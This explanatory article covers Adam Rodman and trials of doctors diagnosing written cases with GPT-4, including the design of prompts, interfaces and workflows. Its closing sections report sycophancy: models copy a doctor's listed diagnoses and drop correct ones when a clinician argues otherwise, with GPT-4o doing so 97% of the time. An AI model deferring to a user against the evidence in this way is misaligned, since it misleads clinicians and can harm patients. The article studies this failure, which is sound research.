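# Adam Rodman on how doctors and AI should work together in diagnosis

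## The trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors who could use it

Adam Rodman is a general internist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston who studies how doctors reason and how artificial intelligence (AI) affects their reasoning. His argument about AI in diagnosis starts from a randomized trial that he helped design and grade. The trial used GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI. LLMs are AI systems that are trained on text and answer in ordinary language. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 did not score measurably better on written cases than doctors who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored higher than both groups. Rodman concluded that access to a good model is not enough, and that someone has to design the doctors' training, the order of work and the interface.

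Rodman also directs AI programs at the hospital's Carl J. Shapiro Institute for Research and Education and is an associate editor of the journal NEJM AI. According to the Massachusetts Medical Society's *Spring Oration Bios* (2026), he is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, where he works on ways to oversee AI that deals directly with patients, and Google Research helps fund his work. His ties to Google are a potential conflict of interest, although the trial tested a competitor's product.

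### Written cases as a test of diagnosis

Researchers have been trying to make computers diagnose patients for almost seventy years. In 1959 Ledley and Lusted proposed testing such machines on difficult written cases, a standard still in use, according to *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), a study with Rodman among its senior authors. In the 1970s computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh coded the reasoning of a master diagnostician, Jack Myers, into a program called INTERNIST-1, which covered more than 500 diseases. It did well on published cases, but entering a single patient's details took over an hour, and the program never caught on. Half a dozen successors had appeared by the mid-1990s, but none came into wide use. Rodman said in The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness*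 (2024), a reprinted New York Times story, that ease of use was only part of the problem, because "doctors had to trust it" as well.

Doctors call a written case of this kind a vignette. It gives the patient's history, physical examination findings and test results, and the reader has to work out what is wrong. The reader usually begins by making a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could plausibly explain the findings. For a patient with an unexplained fever, the list may be long at first, and the doctor then narrows it.

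Most earlier studies of diagnostic software checked only whether the right disease was on the list of possible diagnoses. Rodman and his co-authors also wanted to see the reasoning, so they borrowed an exercise called structured reflection from research on how doctors think. The doctor fills in a grid with the leading candidates and, for each one, the findings that support it and those that count against it, including expected findings that are missing. The exercise began as a way to improve doctors' thinking, and in the trial graders scored the completed grid.

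### Fifty doctors, six cases, one hour

Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran the trial between November 29 and December 29, 2023, and published it in October 2024 as *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. At the time of the trial, 29 of the 50 participants had never used an LLM or used one less than once a month, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

The researchers recruited 50 doctors through email lists at Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess and the University of Virginia. Twenty-six were attendings, who have finished their training, and 24 were residents, who are still in it. Forty-four of the 50 worked in internal medicine, and the median time in practice was three years. The researchers randomly assigned 25 doctors to each of two groups, balanced by career stage. One group could use GPT-4 through a ChatGPT Plus account, as well as any resources doctors normally consult,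 such as the reference work UpToDate or a Google search. The control group could use only the conventional resources, and the researchers explicitly told them not to use an LLM. Everyone had an hour to work on up to six vignettes in random order, with instructions to put the quality of their answers ahead of finishing the set.

Goh and colleagues did not teach doctors in the GPT-4 group how to write a good prompt (the text a user gives to a model) or require them to consult the model at any particular point. They chose this design because many health systems were then handing out chatbot accounts with little or no instruction. The trial therefore tested the effect of having access, which may differ from the effect of skilled use. All 22 doctors whose chat transcripts survived had tried the model. The researchers lost the other three transcripts to a technical fault.

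The vignettes came from a set of 105 cases, all based on real patients, that researchers have used since the 1990s to test diagnostic software. Nobody has released the full set, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Four doctors on the research team picked six cases, leaving out any that were extremely rare or had few plausible explanations. They also took out phrases that would give the answer away. "Livedo reticularis", for example, became a purple, red, lacy rash.

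### Scoring a case of cholesterol embolism

The researchers published one of the six vignettes as an example. A 76-year-old man has severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walks. The pain began a few days after doctors widened one of his coronary arteries with a balloon (angioplasty) and gave him the blood thinner heparin for 48 hours. He feels feverish and tired. Blood tests show new anemia and a buildup of waste products that the kidneys normally clear. Ten years earlier he had heart bypass surgery. The correct diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, in which fragments of cholesterol break off from plaque in an artery and block smaller vessels downstream.

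Participants had to name three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps, such as further tests. A complete answer earned 19 points, including four for the final diagnosis and next steps, according to *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), which reused the vignettes and rubric in a later trial. The table below uses the original trial's points, but the sample entries are illustrations and do not come from the graders' key.

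| Part of the answer | Points available | Sample entry for this case |
|---|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 (1 each) | Cholesterol embolism; narrowed leg arteries; internal bleeding caused by heparin |
| Findings that support each | 6 (up to 2 each) | For cholesterol embolism: onset within days of angioplasty, with new kidney trouble |
| Findings that oppose each | 6 (up to 2 each) | For narrowed leg arteries: the sudden start and the fever |
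| Final diagnosis | 2 | Cholesterol embolism |
| Next steps | 2 | A biopsy to look for cholesterol crystals |

Graders gave one point instead of two for a final diagnosis that was plausible but not the best, or correct but too vague. They gave no points for a wrong diagnosis in the list of three, but they could still give points for sensible reasoning about it.

The diagnostic reasoning score, the percentage of rubric points earned, mostly measures how well someone sets out the evidence. A doctor who completed every part well but gave a final diagnosis that was only plausible would lose one point and score 95%. One who correctly named cholesterol embolism but left the opposing findings blank would lose six points and score 68%. The score is therefore open to the objection that it rewards completeness.

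Rodman was one of three board-certified doctors who graded the answers. Two of them scored each answer independently, without knowing which group it came from, and met to seek consensus when their totals differed by more than 10%. Their agreement was substantial, with a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The blinding may have been weaker for GPT-4's own answers, because the researchers gave them to the graders unaltered. In a later study that Rodman also helped grade, Brodeur and colleagues converted all the lists of diagnoses to one format before grading, because doctors and models write them differently.

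### What access to GPT-4 changed

The doctors completed 244 cases in total. The median score was 76% in the group with GPT-4 and 74% in the control group. That difference is about half a rubric point, since each rubric point is worth a little over five percentage points. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between doctors and between cases, the estimated effect of access to GPT-4 was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8.

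The data are reasonably compatible with any true effect in that interval. Its upper end is 8 percentage points, or about one and a half points on the rubric, so the trial is good evidence against the idea that giving these doctors GPT-4 raised their scores by 10 or 15 percentage points. It does not rule out a gain of 4 or 5 percentage points, or a slight loss. Goh and colleagues made the trial large enough to have a better than 80% chance of detecting an 8-percentage-point difference, but it could easily have missed a benefit half that size. The trial therefore found no significant improvement, but it did not show that GPT-4 made no difference.

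Several of the secondary results suggest a benefit but don't establish one. The odds of a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, but the interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0, and a value of 1 would mean no effect. Doctors who already used LLMs more than once a month scored 5 points higher with access to GPT-4 than without it, with an interval from −7 to 16. The median case took 519 seconds with GPT-4 and 565 without it. The adjusted saving was 82 seconds, with an interval from 195 seconds saved to 31 seconds lost.

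### GPT-4 on its own

For a secondary analysis, the researchers gave GPT-4 the same vignettes and questions, and no doctor revised its answers. They had refined the prompt over several rounds, following established principles of prompt design, and used the same wording for every case. They ran all the cases three times in separate sessions and mixed the answers in with the doctors' for grading. GPT-4's median score was 92%. In the statistical model, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the control group, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

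This result drew the attention, but it is less precise than the main one. It rests on 18 answers, three for each of six cases, which the analysis treated as repeated attempts by a single participant. GPT-4's true lead could be very large or very small. The interval also applies only to the comparison with the control group. For the doctors who could use GPT-4, the comparison is only between medians, 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for the doctors.

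The prompt is just as important to interpreting the comparison. Experts wrote it without time pressure, and it gave the model the entire case and every question. The doctors had the same model but not that prompt, and they had to decide what to type with about nine minutes per case. Goh and colleagues say this may explain the gap, and suggest either teaching doctors to prompt or building ready-made prompts into the software they use.

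Later work with the same six vignettes supports GPT-4's high score more firmly than it supports the size of its lead over the doctors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a customized GPT-4 alone had a median of 89.5%, with different graders and a different prompt. Brodeur and colleagues then tried o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, which reached a median of 97%. But they estimated its advantage over GPT-4 at 4.4 points, with an interval from −19 to 28, and even the interval for its 20-point advantage over doctors with conventional resources just touched zero. Six cases are too few to rank models and doctors who all score well, and a score of 92% leaves little room to show improvement.

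### Rodman's surprise and the authors' warning

Rodman had gone into the study confident that chatbots would help doctors make diagnoses. "I was shocked," he told the New York Times of the outcome. He still thought AI systems should be "doctor extenders" that offer a valuable second opinion, rather than take over. When he read the logs of the doctors' chats, he found that many had not been persuaded when the model disagreed with them. Ethan Goh, the trial's co-lead author, told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, that he was surprised the model's availability made so little difference to the doctors' reasoning, given its potential.

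Goh and colleagues warn against reading the 92% as a case for diagnosis by AI without a doctor's oversight. Human clinicians had prepared every vignette. In the cholesterol case, someone had already asked the man when the pain began, connected his visit with the recent angioplasty, ordered the blood tests and decided which details belonged in the summary. Neither GPT-4 nor the doctors in the trial had to do any of this. Jason Hom, a Stanford hospital physician who was a co-author and one of the graders, says in Handler (2024), in *AI in Medicine*, that the cases were structured and clean, whereas a doctor admitting a patient at two in the morning has to piece the story together from the patient, the family and the ambulance crew. The trial also did not follow anyone's treatment. Goh and colleagues leave it to larger clinical trials to determine whether a better score on the rubric would mean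 better care for a patient.

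## Why access to the model did not help, and what training can change

The trial by Goh and colleagues could not show why access to GPT-4 barely changed the doctors' scores. The researchers have since suggested that the doctors asked the model narrow questions, discounted its answers when it disagreed with them, and had not learned how to use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, treats such causes as untested hypotheses because the trial did not measure them. The scoring rubric may also account for part of the result.

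### Narrow questions

After the trial, Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician and computer scientist and one of its senior authors, looked through the doctors' chat logs. He told the New York Times that the doctors had treated GPT-4 like a search engine, asking, for example, whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer or what could cause eye pain. Only a fraction of them, he said, realized that they could paste in the entire case history and ask for a comprehensive answer.

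An LLM can weigh only the findings it receives. Suppose a doctor working on the cholesterol embolism case asks what causes calf pain when walking. The obvious answer is narrowed leg arteries, and nothing in the question points to another diagnosis, because it leaves out the recent angioplasty, the fever, the anemia and the kidney trouble. If the doctor pastes in the whole case, they can ask the model which findings each diagnosis fails to explain. A narrow question also leaves the doctor to decide which findings matter, and that is much of the work of diagnosis.

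Chen's observation is consistent with GPT-4 scoring higher on its own than the doctors who used it. On its own, the model was given the full case, which most of the doctors apparently did not supply. But Chen did not give a figure for his "fraction", and Goh and colleagues do not report one in their article. It would help to compare the scores of doctors who pasted in the case with the scores of those who did not, though the doctors who thought to paste it in might already have been better diagnosticians or more used to LLMs.

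### Disregarded advice

Rodman read the same logs but emphasized that some doctors kept the diagnosis they already favored even after seeing output from GPT-4 that conflicted with it. "They didn't listen to AI when AI told them things they didn't agree with," he told the New York Times. Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic error at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and was not involved in the trial, said this made sense because people are generally overconfident when they think they are right.

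Rodman's account is slightly at odds with Chen's. Doctors can disregard only advice they have seen, and Chen thought only a fraction of them ever saw how good GPT-4's answers could be. Both may be right, if some doctors asked too little while others got a good answer and set it aside. How many doctors were in each group matters because the remedies differ. Showing a doctor how to paste in a case takes a few minutes, but persuading one to reconsider a diagnosis is probably much harder.

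The evidence for Rodman's explanation is his own reading of the logs. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* also reports that many doctors did not agree with GPT-4's diagnosis or take it into account, but infers this from the difference in scores. The scores would look the same if the doctors had never asked for a diagnosis. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, the trial did not identify overconfidence as the reason for the limited benefit. To establish that, someone would have to go through each disagreement and record who was right and whether the doctor deferred to the model. Rejecting the model's advice is a mistake only when the advice is good. GPT-4's 92% is a share of rubric points, not a rate of correct diagnoses, so it doesn't show how often the advice was good.

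Ethan Goh described the problem as one of trust. He told Stanford HAI that doctors need to consider the AI's view valid and potentially correct, and that they might do so more readily if they understood how a model was trained and on what material. He also thought a model built for health care might inspire more confidence than a general chatbot. But he wanted doctors to check the model's answers and not treat them as final.

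### Lack of training

Goh and colleagues acknowledge that training doctors to write prompts could have improved their exchanges with GPT-4. In their later trial, Everett and colleagues also cite poor skill and little experience with prompting as a proposed explanation for the 2024 result.

The original trial provides one weak test of whether unfamiliarity was the obstacle. If it was, doctors who already used LLMs should have benefited more from access. Doctors who used one more than once a month had an estimated gain of 5 percentage points, compared with a loss of 0.5 for the rest. This is the expected direction, but the intervals around the two estimates overlap widely, and the more experienced group had only 21 doctors, nine of whom had access to GPT-4. These doctors had also taught themselves, so their results are weak evidence of what a course would do.

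A companion trial led by Goh makes it harder to blame the result mainly on a lack of training. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) tested management reasoning, which covers choices about tests and treatment that depend heavily on the patient's circumstances. For example, a two-centimeter lung nodule found by chance may call for an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, but repeat scans if the patient has a limited life expectancy.

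The management trial began one day after the diagnostic trial and used the same model. The researchers randomly assigned 92 doctors to use either GPT-4 plus conventional resources or conventional resources alone. Each doctor had an hour for five vignettes, in which information arrived in stages, as it would in a hospital. The doctors received only basic training in LLMs, again to match how health systems were introducing the models.

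Doctors with GPT-4 had a mean score of 43.0%, against 35.7% for the control group. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, which was not measurably different from the score of the doctors who used it. The confidence interval for that comparison ran from 7 points below the doctors' score to 9 points above it. The doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case than the control group.

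So doctors can gain from GPT-4 with very little instruction, at least on some tasks. A lack of training may have reduced the benefit in the diagnostic trial, but it does not by itself explain why no clear benefit appeared. The explanation also cannot simply be that GPT-4 helps with management and not with diagnosis, because doctors with GPT-4 scored 12 points higher (interval 3 to 21) on the management trial's questions about diagnostic decisions.

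The two trials may also disagree less than they seem to. The diagnostic trial did not rule out a gain of 6.5 points, although a point on one rubric is not equivalent to a point on the other. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists the task, the information available, the scoring and the interaction with the model as possible reasons for the contrast. The difference in task could even support Rodman's explanation. A management question often has no single right answer, so a doctor may have a less settled opinion to defend when the model suggests something else, but neither trial tested this.

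### Points for writing things down

Chen has also suggested that the doctors may have reasoned better than they wrote. He told Stanford HAI that once people feel they have the diagnosis, they may not "waste time or space" explaining how they reached it. He added that experts often cannot say exactly why they made a correct decision. GPT-4 will fill in every box on a form when asked, and it doesn't get tired or run short of time.

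The rubric makes this a serious objection, because 15 of its 19 points are for the three listed diagnoses and the evidence for and against them. A doctor might quickly recognize cholesterol embolism, set out the evidence on it in full and order the right tests, but name two sensible alternatives with only part of the evidence for and against each. That doctor would lose one point in each of four boxes and score 15 out of 19, or 79%. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-4 alone, a gap of about three points on this scale, which is less than the four points this doctor would lose through brevity.

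The trial's statistics weakly suggest that the final diagnosis measures something partly separate from the rest of the rubric. Goh and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the parts of a test rise and fall together. It was 0.64 for the whole rubric and 0.67 without the final diagnosis. The increase is small, but removing a part that measures the same thing as the others usually lowers alpha.

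The objection applies mainly to the comparison with GPT-4 alone. Both groups of doctors had the same rubric and time limit, so a preference for short answers should have affected them about equally. Doctors with GPT-4 could easily have used it to fill the empty boxes, but most seem not to have done so. The rubric could still have hidden a real benefit if GPT-4 mostly helped doctors reach the right diagnosis, because the final diagnosis counts for so little of the score. The trial's separate results for the final diagnosis leaned towards the doctors with GPT-4 but were too imprecise to settle the question.

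Other studies suggest that doctors score higher on written answers when they write more and have more time. In the management trial, scores rose by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters. Once the researchers adjusted for length, GPT-4's benefit fell from 6.5 points to 3.7, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.7. This adjustment may understate the benefit, because a doctor who learns something useful from the model has more to write. The rubric also had no penalty for wrong answers, which favors anyone who writes more. For *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues (2026) dropped open-ended questions from their test after a pilot, partly because low scores often reflected a lack of time rather than gaps in knowledge.

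Access to an LLM can help even when written reasoning is not scored. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, the main measure was whether the top diagnosis was correct. Students with ChatGPT-4o got it right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those with traditional resources only. Students have much more to gain than practicing internists and may be less attached to their first ideas, so the result does not directly apply to the doctors in the 2024 trial.

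### What doctors would have to learn

Rodman and his co-authors jointly made the training proposal in the 2024 paper. Goh and colleagues note that most advice on prompting is to give the model details of the task, the context and the instructions. For a diagnostic case, this would mean supplying the whole history and the test results, saying what the answer is for, and asking for evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. They also call for a broader redesign of medical education and practice around the new tools.

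Prompting lessons address the habit Chen noticed but do much less about the one Rodman noticed, because a doctor can write an excellent prompt and still dismiss the reply. A course that addressed both would have to include practice with cases in which the doctor and the model disagree, some where the model is right and others where the doctor's first idea is right.

Medical schools have begun to teach some of this. Stanford now requires AI training for all its medical and physician assistant students. Lloyd Minor, the dean, said in WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025) that the course starts with how LLMs work and how they differ from a simple internet search, and that it encourages students to use them. WBUR also reported that only 14% of American medical schools had developed some form of generative AI curriculum by 2024.

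### Trials with trained doctors

The trial closest to the 2024 one took place in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 licensed doctors took a course on AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without an LLM. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at LUMS, a university in Lahore, led the study. LUMS describes the course as 20 hours of structured training that included how to recognize the AI's mistakes. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), a registry entry for what appears to be the same trial, lists a minimum of 10 hours on using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output.

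The doctors had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, and 58 of them finished the study. Those with the LLM had a mean diagnostic reasoning score of 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources. Both groups spent about the same time per case. The table shows this result alongside those of the two American trials. The diagnostic trial's scores for the doctors and for GPT-4 alone are medians, and the other scores are means.

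| Trial | Training | Doctors with LLM | Doctors without | Effect of access, in percentage points (95% interval) | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, United States, 50 doctors | None | 76% | 74% | 2 (−4 to 8) | 92% |
| Management, United States, 92 doctors | Basic | 43.0% | 35.7% | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, Pakistan, 58 doctors | 20 hours | 71.4% | 42.6% | 27.5 (22.8 to 32.2) | 11.5 points above doctors with LLM |

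Every doctor in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, including those in the control group, so the table does not show that more training brings more benefit. Because the researchers randomized access to the LLM, the 27.5 points are the effect of access among trained doctors. To find out what the training added, one would have to subtract the effect of access among similar doctors without training. Subtracting the American trial's 2 points would attribute 25.5 points to training, but the two trials were too different for that. The Pakistani control group scored far lower than the American one despite having more time, which left much more room for improvement, and the Pakistani trial used the newer GPT-4o. A trial that randomized both training and access, with four groups, could separate the two effects.

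A larger study has a similar problem. Qunaibi and colleagues tested 326 doctors from 39 countries, gave them a 90-minute online course, and tested them again. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share of doctors who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6% to 59%. The second test used different questions, so the doctors could not simply remember the answers. However, they could use GPT-4 only in the second test, and there was no control group. A doctor who had skipped the course could have pasted the multiple-choice questions into the model just as easily, so the improvement may be due much more to GPT-4 than to the course. The participants were also unusually willing, since only about a fifth of the eligible doctors completed the study.

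Even after training, the Pakistani doctors who used the LLM scored 11.5 points lower than the LLM alone, with an interval from 5.5 to 17.5. Yet according to LUMS, doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi said these involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. A doctor who had learned only to defer to the model would have done worse on those cases. Teaching doctors when to overrule the model may be the harder part of training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a later Pakistani trial of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases still scored 14 points lower than those who received error-free advice.

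## Redesigning the order of work and the interface

In the 2024 paper, Goh and colleagues proposed changing the chatbot as well as training doctors to use it. Hospitals could build prewritten prompts into their clinical software, and the model could point out findings that do not fit the diagnoses a doctor is considering. Rodman then co-authored a trial of a system like this. Doctors scored higher with it than with conventional resources, but it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the design.

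### Built-in prompts and findings that do not fit

Jonathan Chen saw in the chat logs that doctors asked the model narrow questions. With a built-in prompt, the software would instead send the model the whole case and ask for a full analysis, so the doctor would not need to know what to paste in or how to ask.

Rodman's slides for a talk, *Towards an AI Second Opinion*, include such a prompt, called "Reasoning Prompt". It tells the model to act as an emergency physician who receives a case in stages. After each stage, the model must list every plausible diagnosis, the findings for and against each one, and its likelihood as a percentage, and then suggest tests. The slides apply the prompt to a young woman with lupus and a recent blood clot in the lungs, starting with the triage nurse's note and then adding the examination, scans and blood tests.

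Rodman saw in the logs that doctors kept their favored diagnosis when GPT-4 suggested a different one. A model can address this by pointing out findings that the doctor's diagnosis does not explain. Suppose a doctor working on the cholesterol embolism case has settled on narrowed leg arteries. If the model only names cholesterol embolism, the doctor can dismiss it as another opinion. Pointing out that narrowed leg arteries do not explain the new kidney trouble gives the doctor a specific problem to solve. But the model can do this reliably only if it is given the doctor's diagnosis, which can distort its own analysis.

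### A custom GPT-4 for two opinions

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues customized GPT-4 with a long system prompt (standing instructions written in advance) and did not retrain the model. The trial took place between December 2024 and January 2025, and the final version of the paper appeared in 2026. Chen and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, were the senior authors. The paper credits Rodman only with reviewing and editing the manuscript, so its arguments are the group's and not specifically his.

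In the AI-second workflow, the doctor first worked alone with conventional resources and wrote a full answer, then pasted the case and that answer into the system. GPT-4 was supposed to analyze the case independently, and it listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps. The doctors had to give only three of each, and the designers wanted the longer lists to broaden the doctors' thinking.

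The system then displayed a synthesis of the two opinions in a table of candidate diagnoses. The table showed whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed each diagnosis, with a short critique of the evidence for and against it. For the cholesterol case, the table might list narrowed leg arteries as the doctor's diagnosis and cholesterol embolism as the AI's, with a comment that only the embolism explains the kidney trouble. The system then invited the doctor to discuss anything in the analysis before keeping or revising the original answer.

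In the AI-first workflow, the doctor pasted in the case and read GPT-4's analysis before writing anything. The synthesis was available afterwards but optional.

The open discussion let doctors catch mistakes. One doctor in the AI-first group noticed that GPT-4 had described a patient as feverish when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. GPT-4's reply acknowledged the error. The system also left out the synthesis in 10% of AI-second cases and could give different doctors different diagnoses for the same vignette.

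### Results of the two workflows

The trial included 70 doctors, almost all in internal medicine, who completed 254 cases. The vignettes, time limit and rubric were the same as in 2024. Everett and colleagues randomized whole sessions of up to five doctors rather than individuals, which may explain why the groups were uneven. For a baseline, they graded the answers that AI-second doctors wrote before consulting GPT-4.

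| | AI-first | AI-second | Conventional resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 27 | 43 | The same 43, before seeing the AI's analysis |
| Cases | 108 | 146 | 146 |
| Mean diagnostic reasoning score | 85% | 82% | 75% |
| Gain over conventional resources, in percentage points (95% interval) | 9.9 (4.7 to 15.0) | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) | – |
| Mean time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds | Not reported separately |

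The 3-point difference between the workflows was not statistically significant, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

The paper gives three figures for GPT-4 alone, all apparently based on the same 30 answers. The results section reports a mean of 87%, the discussion reports a median of 89.5%, and the abstract reports 90%, which seems to be the median, rounded. The doctors' scores are also means, so the 87% is the figure to compare them with.

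The order of work may matter more for the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions, than for weighing the evidence. AI-first doctors scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these decisions than AI-second doctors (interval 1.1 to 16), about a third of a point out of the four available. The two groups scored almost the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The 8.9-point advantage is a secondary result, and the researchers tested it with a simple t-test. That test ignores that each doctor contributed several cases, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests.

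Each doctor in the AI-second workflow answered every case twice, which shows how individual answers changed. After the doctors consulted GPT-4, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Eight of the improved cases went from zero to full marks. Eleven of the 12 that got worse lost one point, and the other lost two.

So about 8% of cases got worse, roughly one for every four that improved. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how the errors would affect patients, which a rubric cannot measure. Everett and colleagues call for a safety assessment of how often such errors happen and how severe they are. Better decisions also do not guarantee better health. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports on a different tool that improved decisions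 without significantly changing patients' short-term outcomes.

### Did the tailoring cause the gain?

Everett and colleagues conclude that the gains in the new trial are "attributable not to improvements in base model capability but to tailoring the LLM". Doctors with conventional resources scored about the same in both trials, 74% in 2024 and 75% in the new one, and GPT-4 alone did no better than before. Access to ordinary GPT-4 had produced no significant gain in the 2024 trial, but access to the custom version produced one in the new trial. In their 2025 preprint, they had written more cautiously of "potential gains" from tailoring.

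The comparison is good evidence that a stronger model was not the reason. It is much weaker evidence that customization was, because no group in the new trial used ordinary GPT-4 and other things had also changed since 2024.

One change was that a facilitator began every session by demonstrating how to copy the whole vignette into the system. That alone would remove the problem Chen identified, and it might have worked just as well with an ordinary chatbot.

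The doctors were also more familiar with AI. Forty-seven of the 70 used generative AI more than once a month, compared with 21 of 50 in 2024. Everett and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but they report that 32% of doctors in the earlier trial were first-time users, while the 2024 paper lists 8 of 50, or 16%, as never having used an LLM. The estimated gain for regular LLM users in 2024 was 5 points, close to the 6.8 points in the AI-second group, though the 2024 estimate is very imprecise.

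Another problem is that the AI-second result compares the same doctors' scores before and after they used AI. People often improve an answer when they revisit it, and no group in the trial revised its answers without AI. The doctors also knew they would get a second attempt, so they may have put less effort into the first. Their baseline score of 75% suggests they did not hold back much, since it matches the 2024 control group's, though different doctors graded the two groups. The AI-first result avoids the revision problem because it compares separate groups, but the AI-first doctors could spend all their time on a single answer.

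The two trials may not disagree, because the 2024 interval included the AI-second gain. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the AI-second gain about 5 points above the 2024 gain, with an interval from −2 to 11, and the AI-first gain about 8 points above it, with an interval starting at about zero.

It is also unclear whether the benefit came from the synthesis, the most distinctive part of the design. AI-first doctors could skip it, and they scored at least as well as AI-second doctors, who usually saw it automatically. A kidney-disease trial, the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, also found a benefit without any such collaboration. Doctors who received fixed suggestions from the model included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for unassisted doctors. The control group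 had no competing resources, which probably enlarged the difference. Still, showing the doctor a complete analysis may account for much of the benefit, and a built-in prompt could provide that analysis without a synthesis.

To isolate the effect of tailoring, a trial would have to give every doctor the same demonstration and then randomize them to the custom system or ordinary GPT-4. Another group that revised its answers without AI would show how much a second look alone helps.

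### Anchoring by doctors and by the model

In the AI-first workflow, the doctor may anchor on the model, meaning that seeing its opinion first pulls the doctor's own judgment towards it. Everett and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, citing an earlier radiology study that found such an effect, but their trial did not test it directly. Anchoring could explain the AI-first group's advantage on the final diagnosis and next steps. GPT-4 did very well on these six vignettes, so a doctor who leaned towards its answer would usually have scored higher. On cases the model gets wrong, anchoring would lower the doctor's score.

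In the AI-second workflow, the model can anchor on the doctor's answer. The system prompt instructed GPT-4 to finish its own analysis before considering that answer, but the facilitator noticed in the transcripts that it did not always do so. The researchers compared 29 answers GPT-4 gave after receiving a doctor's opinion (AI-second) with 29 it gave to the same vignettes without one (AI-first). GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases and 3% of the AI-first cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

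The sample was small, covered only two of the six vignettes, and was not part of the original plan. But the difference is large and has a plausible explanation. An LLM generates its answer from all the text it receives, including the doctor's opinion, even when it is instructed to ignore that opinion. Everett and colleagues also point to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. Developers train models on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

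A model that copies the doctor's list undermines the purpose of a second opinion. If the synthesis says that doctor and AI both favor a diagnosis, the doctor will probably feel more confident, even when the model has only repeated what the doctor wrote. Copying also removes useful disagreement. According to *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of a 2026 editorial by Rodman and Laura Zwaan, a mismatch between doctor and model could prompt the doctor to think again. For example, the model might rely on how common a disease is in the population, while the doctor adjusts for the local setting.

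### How far a doctor's opinion moves a model

A larger study, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues), followed in March 2026. Its authors include Chen and Horvitz but not Rodman. The study tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each model received a case alone, with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, or with misleading advice that left out the correct diagnosis and recommended steps an inexperienced doctor might plausibly take. The system prompt came from the earlier trial and told the models not to mimic the doctor.

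With the expert's advice, models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though some of this gain came from copying the answer from the expert's list. With the misleading advice, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the answers that doctors had written in the earlier trial, this time for all six vignettes. The model's list matched at least three of the doctor's diagnoses in 8.3% of runs when it was given only the case, and in 79.4% when it was also given the doctor's answer. This is much firmer evidence of anchoring than the original sample of 58, although no doctor took part in these reruns.

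Choosing a less compliant model helps protect correct diagnoses from a doctor's mistaken arguments, but it may also make the model's own mistakes harder to correct. When a simulated doctor argued for a wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned the correct one 97% of the time. GPT-5, when set to reason at length before answering, did so only about 6% or 7% of the time. But when GPT-5 was wrong and the doctor argued for the correct diagnosis, it changed its answer in only about a quarter of cases.

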